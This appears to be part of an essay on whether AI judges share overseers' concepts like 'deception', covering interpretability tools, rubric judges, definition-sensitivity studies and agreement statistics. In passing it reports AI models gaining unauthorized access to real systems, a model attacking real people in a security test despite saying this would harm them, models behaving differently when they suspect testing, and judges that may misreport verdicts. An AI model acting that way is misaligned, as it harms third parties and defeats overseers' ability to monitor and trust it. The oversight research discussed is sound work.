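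This is a good example of behaviour changing as a concept's inferential role predicts, since the models drew consequences that the dialogues never mentioned. But it doesn't locate any state inside the models or show that "I" changed its reference. People who become convinced that they are immortal souls still refer to the same person when they say "I", and only their conception of that person has changed.

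### Reading activations as text

Newer tools translate activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. More accurate reconstructions earned a higher reward. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

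That confirmation was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The tool also has the first problem with probes, because a network that can describe activations in fluent English is powerful enough to infer things that the original model did not.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they call the result preliminary.

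Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks produce their behaviour, but it now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

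### What each account can conclude

For an inferentialist, the most valuable internal evidence shows how the model gets from grounds to conclusions. If one state responds to all four conditions for deception, and changing that state alters both the verdict and what the model infers from the verdict, then the model's inferences pass through something like a concept. A system that stores its answers separately, as Blockhead does, would have no such shared state.

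Brandom's followers can learn less from a model's internals, because no pattern of activations amounts to a commitment. But they might still want to know whether a retraction is more than politeness. If a model responds "You're right" to an auditor while a well-tested probe still indicates "deceptive", its later verdicts will probably match the one it retracted.

On an ability account, internal evidence helps to distinguish a slip from a missing ability. Suppose a model classifies a long transcript as free of deception, but an internal state associated with deception was active when it processed a seller's deceptive reply. The model may have recognised the deception and then lost track of it. If the state stayed inactive but does become active for other kinds of deception, the model may be unable to recognise this kind.

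Theories that explain reference by structure or function need evidence that the model uses its internal states, and they also have to establish whether those states represent the world or only patterns in text. Researchers have decoded the locations of landmarks from a model's activations, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such a match could be a coincidence. The match could also exist only because the model has captured patterns in text that resemble the layout of the world. For example, places that are close together often appear in the same documents. Researchers could test this with neighbouring towns on either side of a closed border, which people seldom mention together. If the model's states put these towns close together, and the model relies on those states to answer questions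 about distance, it is probably tracking more than which names occur together. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the world.

A state's function depends on how training shaped it, and researchers can't determine this from the finished network. But developers can save copies of a model during training. Nordfors examined eight such copies of OLMo-2-7B and found that the neurons for abstract patterns had formed a distinct band by 51 billion tokens, before training ended at 3,896 billion. Researchers can use these copies to find out when a state appeared, and could also retrain a model without certain texts or rewards to find out what the state depends on.

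For a social externalist, a complete record of a model's parameters would not show everything about its concepts. If Earth and Twin Earth trained identical models on identical books, a probe built for one model would work equally well on the other, but it would be a probe for H2O on Earth and for XYZ on Twin Earth. The difference depends on which liquid the people who wrote the books drank and washed in, and neither network contains a record of that.

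## When a model's judgement can be relied on in oversight

People who oversee AI systems can't read everything those systems write, so they leave much of the reading to model judges. Many of these judges grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. One criterion might be that the answer names a suitable type of drug and the right starting dose. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.

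Other model judges apply rules. For example, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) report in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that online platforms use language models to decide what counts as "hate speech" or "incitement". In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", because a law prohibited such books.

Judges also look for misconduct. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), say that language models now commonly review AI agents' actions and written reasoning. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access,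 and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. The search found four incidents. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of them because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts, so a better judge would not have found it either.

A judge's verdict is useful only if the judge means the same thing by its words as the overseers do. If a judge calls any false report "deceptive", its list of 60 deceptive reports is just a list of 60 false ones, and overseers may punish people for honest mistakes. Overseers can reduce this risk by writing down what they mean. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes honest mistakes, openly harmful behaviour, and deceptive plans that a model considers and then abandons. It counts withholding information as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. But the judge can still misapply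 the terms "attempt" and "false impression".

### What sharing a concept would guarantee

If a judge's word "deceptive" refers to deception, then the judge is wrong about deception when it calls an honest mistake deceptive, and overseers can overrule it on those grounds. But shared reference doesn't make the judge accurate, just as deferring to botanists about what "elm" means doesn't make someone good at identifying elms.

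A shared inferential role lets overseers predict what the judge will conclude. They can expect its verdict on a seller to depend on what the seller knew. They can also expect it to infer from a "deceptive" verdict that the buyer was misinformed, which matters if the judge then drafts a warning to the buyer. To make these predictions, overseers also need to know what the judge takes the facts to be, because even a judge that makes all the right inferences will reach the wrong conclusion from forged evidence.

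On an ability account, evidence that a judge has the concept is a reason to rely on the judge in cases like the ones researchers tested. But a new case can be like those in some ways and not in others. A judge that did well on 500 short conversations about used cars might also do well on short conversations about flats, but badly on a year of emails about used cars. Overseers can't tell from its score on the 500 conversations which of these differences matters.

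### Four explanations of one wrong verdict

Suppose a buyer asks about a car's brakes, and the seller truthfully replies that a garage checked them last month. The model judging the reply has the garage's letter, which says the brakes are worn, and proof that the seller read it, yet it classifies the reply as "not deceptive". At least four different failures could produce this verdict.

| Failure | What went wrong | How to check | What might help |
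| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong concept | The judge counts only false statements as deception. | Try other true but misleading statements. | A clearer definition, or training on such cases |
| Wrong facts | The judge thinks the garage found the brakes sound. | Ask the judge what the garage found. | Better evidence, or a second reading of the letter |
| Slip | The judge usually gets such cases right but missed this one. | Run the same prompt many times. | A majority vote over several runs |
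| Misreporting | The judge works out that the reply is deceptive but reports that it isn't. | Compare the verdict with its reasoning, its activations and its answers in other settings. | Changes to what training rewards, and independent monitors |

The data in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* include likely examples of the first two failures. Participants wrote short arguments for claims, and the researchers labelled an argument deceptive if it contradicted what its writer believed. One participant believed that camels' humps store fat but argued that they store water. The model Mistral-7B judged the argument honest because it took the writer to be correcting a misconception, so it seems to have had the facts wrong. Another participant believed that humps store water but argued that they store fat. Mistral judged this honest too, because the information was correct. That reason suggests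 that the model has the wrong concept of deception, since people can say true things that they don't believe. The deceptive label on the second argument is also debatable, because readers would learn something true about camels and so, on the traditional definition, would not be deceived about them.

The models in that study are now old, and they did little better than chance on these texts. A more capable judge might not have done much better, because a short argument about camels may contain no evidence of what its author believes. In such cases, overseers need additional evidence, such as the garage's letter, more than they need a more capable judge.

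Voting helps with slips. If a judge errs at random in 10% of runs, a majority vote over three runs is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. It doesn't help at all if the judge makes the same mistake every time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), majority voting gave consistent but diminishing gains when judges checked the work of research and coding agents. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges tended to fail on the same items, which may explain why panels of diverse judges did not help there.

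The closest evidence of misreporting comes from a model acting as an agent rather than a judge. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A judge might likewise answer a researcher's question correctly but give a different answer when its verdict has consequences. A judge may also behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to suspect this in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts.

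### An invented example with 1,000 reports

Imagine a company whose AI agents submit 1,000 reports a month. Twenty are deceptive, ten through plain lies and ten through true but misleading statements. Another 40 contain honest mistakes. The company's judge relies heavily on whether a report says anything false. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of report | Number | Flagged as deceptive | Not flagged |
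| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lie | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Misleading truth | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Honest mistake | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Accurate and honest | 940 | 19 | 921 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The judge catches 11 of the 20 deceptive reports and misses nine, eight of which are misleading truths. It also raises 49 false alarms, so only 18% of the reports it flags are deceptive. Its verdicts are still correct 94.2% of the time because most reports are accurate and honest, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct 98% of the time.

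Now suppose that the developers had tested the judge on 100 plain lies and 100 accurate, honest reports. At the same rates, it would have caught 90 of the lies and wrongly flagged two of the honest reports, for an accuracy of 94%. From that result, the developers would have expected it to catch 18 of the 20 deceptive reports and raise about 20 false alarms. Its overall accuracy in use would match the test almost exactly, so that figure would give them no reason to suspect a fault.

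The share of deceptive reports that the judge catches is a weighted average,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the proportions of plain lies and misleading truths among the deceptive reports, and r₁ and r₂ are the proportions of each that the judge catches. In this example, R = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In a test set with no misleading truths, w₂ is zero, so the result doesn't depend on r₂ at all. The proportions can also change after the test. If further training discourages the agents from telling lies that the judge catches, and misleading truths come to make up 90% of their deceptive reports, R falls to 0.27 although the judge is the same as before.

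Checking only the flagged reports wouldn't reveal the problem either. Overseers would find nine plain lies and two misleading truths, and might conclude that misleading truths are rare. They would also have to check some of the 940 unflagged reports, but a random sample of 100 would contain none of the nine missed cases about 36% of the time. A test set with many examples of all four kinds of report would be much more informative.

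AISI acknowledged a similar limitation in a monitor it built to detect cheating by models. Its staff tested the monitor on examples of cheating they had found by hand, which are unlikely to include the kinds people tend to overlook. They warned that the monitor might miss other cases and that its counts were therefore lower bounds.

### Changing the definition

Researchers can test whether a judge applies the overseers' definition by changing the definition while keeping the case the same. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, using 25 definitions of six contested concepts, including terrorism, hate speech and fake news. They had three models label the same texts under competing definitions and under paraphrases of a single definition. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels,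 depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and model, switching changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as paraphrasing.

The 61% is for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, and we can learn little from it about individual texts, because they were single sentences that lacked facts some of the definitions require, such as facts about the news outlet. Under most of the prompts, Sonnet gave nearly all of them the same label. The other results still show that current models respond to the definitions they receive, but not that they apply them correctly, because Mamaev and colleagues counted how many labels changed, not how many were correct. The effect of paraphrasing is also a warning to overseers that they could change many verdicts just by rewording a rule.

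Smaller and older models respond less to definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in a set of coding rules, so that the label "rally" might come with the definition of another kind of protest. On 1,000 news reports of American protests, Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the shuffled definitions 10.75% of the time and the original label 55.8%. Further training on human labels made the models more accurate on ordinary tests but also more likely to keep using the original labels.

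A model that ignores such a strange instruction may still have the concept *rally*. But the experiment supports Mishra and colleagues' main point that high accuracy doesn't show which rule a judge is applying, because in an ordinary test the definition, the label's usual meaning and any worked examples all lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues also found that adding similar, already labelled texts to the prompt raised scores substantially on two of three tasks. A simple vote among those texts' labels, without a language model, produced 74% to 93% of that gain.

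Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, studied how models moderate images under different policies. A medical site, for example, may allow nudity that a family service bans. They combined 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test items. On a score that gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes, Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6, GPT-5.4 got 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 18.8. The three models' ordinary accuracy was between 57% and 74%, compared with 89% for people. But a much smaller model scored 72.1 after training that included pairs of policies, one allowing an image and the other banning it. Similar training with pairs of honest and deceptive reports might help a judge that confuses deception with falsehood.

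The weakest results come from Bagaria and colleagues, who reversed the meaning of rubrics for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The judge's verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. In a separate test, they paired answers written to satisfy a criterion with answers written to violate it, and the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of the 493 pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the reversed material, some of which may have been faulty. These results are therefore weak evidence about the best current judges, but anyone who uses a small judge to save money should run the same kind of test.

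### Agreement that hides disagreement

Overseers who trust a verdict because several judges agree on it may be relying on agreement that would be expected by chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess a chatbot's answers to about 350 prompts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For English prompts about violence and other obvious harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer was safe, with an alpha of 0.60. For prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Most of the judges called nearly everything in the second group safe, so they would often have agreed by chance.

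Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the answers in that group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. It may have had the same concept of safety as the other judges but a stricter conception of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that using a single judge hides disputes like this one, because when a term has several legitimate interpretations, the judge applies one and people may never discuss the others.

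A model can also get the overall rate of a problem right while getting many individual cases wrong. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), six models checked documents for defects such as false facts, using instructions copied from those for human reviewers. Three of the models found defects at about the same rate as the human reviewers, but in different documents. The best model's agreement with the reviewers was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92. Such a model may be good enough to estimate how common a problem is, but not to accuse anyone of causing it.

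People don't always agree closely with one another. On one dataset in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, compared with 0.562 for humans. The paper recommends that anyone reporting a judge's reliability also state which cases it judged.

### Concepts that differ only where nobody can check

Someone has to know the right answer to check whether a judge's verdicts are correct, and not just whether they change with the definition or agree with other judges' verdicts. In training, a judge might learn the concept *deception* or the concept *deception that a careful reviewer could detect*. If careful reviewers label all the training and test cases, and the developers leave out any that the reviewers can't settle, the two concepts give the same verdict on every labelled case. They differ when a report is too technical, or a record of an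 agent's actions too long, for any reviewer to find the deception in it, and those are the cases where overseers need the judge most.

More labelled cases of the same kind won't help. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the judge has the concept *deception*, H₂ the hypothesis that it has the other concept, and E its verdicts on the labelled cases. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

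Both hypotheses predict the same verdicts, so the ratio in the first brackets is 1, and any number of correct verdicts would leave the odds unchanged. Quus also agreed with addition on every past case, but anyone could have tested for it by adding larger numbers.

Overseers can sometimes make more cases checkable. For example, one team could write deceptive reports and keep a record of how each one misleads, then give the reports to reviewers and the judge without the record. The useful cases are the ones that the reviewers miss. Suppose a judge with the concept *deception* would catch 60% of these and a judge with the other concept only 5%. If the judge catches six out of ten, the ratio is

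(0.6 / 0.05)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 94,000,

which is very strong evidence for *deception*, assuming that the cases are independent and the two rates are about right. Overseers can also wait. If a lawsuit in December reveals a fraud that reviewers missed in March, they can see whether the judge flags the March documents, provided that it hasn't read about the lawsuit.

These methods still do not cover deception that people can neither devise nor discover later. To rely on a judge in such cases, overseers would need evidence from inside the model, or a good reason to think that training favours one concept over the other.

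### When people defer to the judge

A social externalist can say that a judge's word "deception" refers to deception because the judge defers to human speakers. This becomes circular if those speakers start to defer to the judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people provided more than 7,000 labels for texts, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people often adopted them. When the researchers scored models against the assisted labels instead of labels from unassisted people, a model's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1) was as much as 0.56 higher on some categories.

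Here is a simple example. If reviewers working alone would agree with a judge 70% of the time, but accept its verdict in half the cases where they would have disagreed, the measured agreement is

0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 85%.

If developers train the next judge on the old judge's labels, it will learn some of the old judge's mistakes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment "interpretive lock-in".

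If people began deferring to model judges about what counts as deception, the word "deception" would at first keep its reference, so the judges' mistakes would still be mistakes, though people would be less likely to notice them. If the deference lasted long enough, "deceptive" might come to mean whatever the judges flag, and the judges would then be right only because the word had changed its meaning. Overseers can guard against this by having some people label cases before they see the judge's verdict.

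Even independent labels don't help if people and the judge work from the same faulty instructions. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates this problem with a definition of protest that excludes violent events. The simulated people and the simulated model both receive the definition without that exclusion. The people follow their instructions perfectly and still label violent events as protests, so comparing the model's labels with theirs would not reveal the error.

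### Is measured reliability enough?

Someone who runs a judge may think that asking whether it has concepts adds nothing. People trust a thermometer because it has been accurate, without asking whether it has the concept *temperature*. On this view, overseers should regularly check a random sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate how often it is wrong. Several of the philosophical disputes do seem irrelevant to overseers. For example, two identical judges with different histories might differ in what their words refer to, but they would give the same verdicts.

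Statisticians have developed methods that fit this view well. Mamaev and colleagues discuss prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of expert labels to correct an estimate based on a model's labels. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

In the invented example, the judge flags 6% of the 1,000 reports. If experts find four deceptive reports in a random sample of 200, and the judge flagged 12 of the 200, the corrected rate is 6% + (2% − 6%) = 2%, which matches the true rate. An unlucky sample would give a different figure, but the method also provides a margin of error. That margin remains valid however inaccurate the judge is, so experts can use the method without knowing what concept the judge has.

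This is a good solution when overseers only want to know how common deception is. Mamaev and colleagues explain that it assumes every case has some chance of being in the sample and experts can label each one correctly. The second assumption fails if a text lacks information that the definition requires, or if no expert can detect the deception. The corrected rate also doesn't show which 20 reports are deceptive.

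Overseers also need a definition of deception to measure the judge's reliability against. They must decide whether honest mistakes count as deception before they can say how often the judge is wrong. A defender of the reliability view can accept this, since the definition concerns the overseers' concept, not the judge's.

The view has more trouble with new kinds of cases. Overseers who knew only that the judge catches 55% of deceptive reports would not expect this to fall to 27% when the agents switched from lies to misleading truths. Overseers who suspected that the judge was tracking falsehood could have predicted a fall. Measuring the judge's reliability separately for true and false statements would also have worked, but overseers would have needed a reason to divide the reports that way rather than by length or department. A hypothesis about the judge's concept provides that reason,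 though it would be just as useful if they called it a hypothesis about the judge's decision rule.

Overseers can manage without a hypothesis about what the judge responds to as long as new reports resemble the ones they have sampled. But if agents adapt to the judge, past samples may contain few or no examples of the agents' new methods, and overseers will need one.
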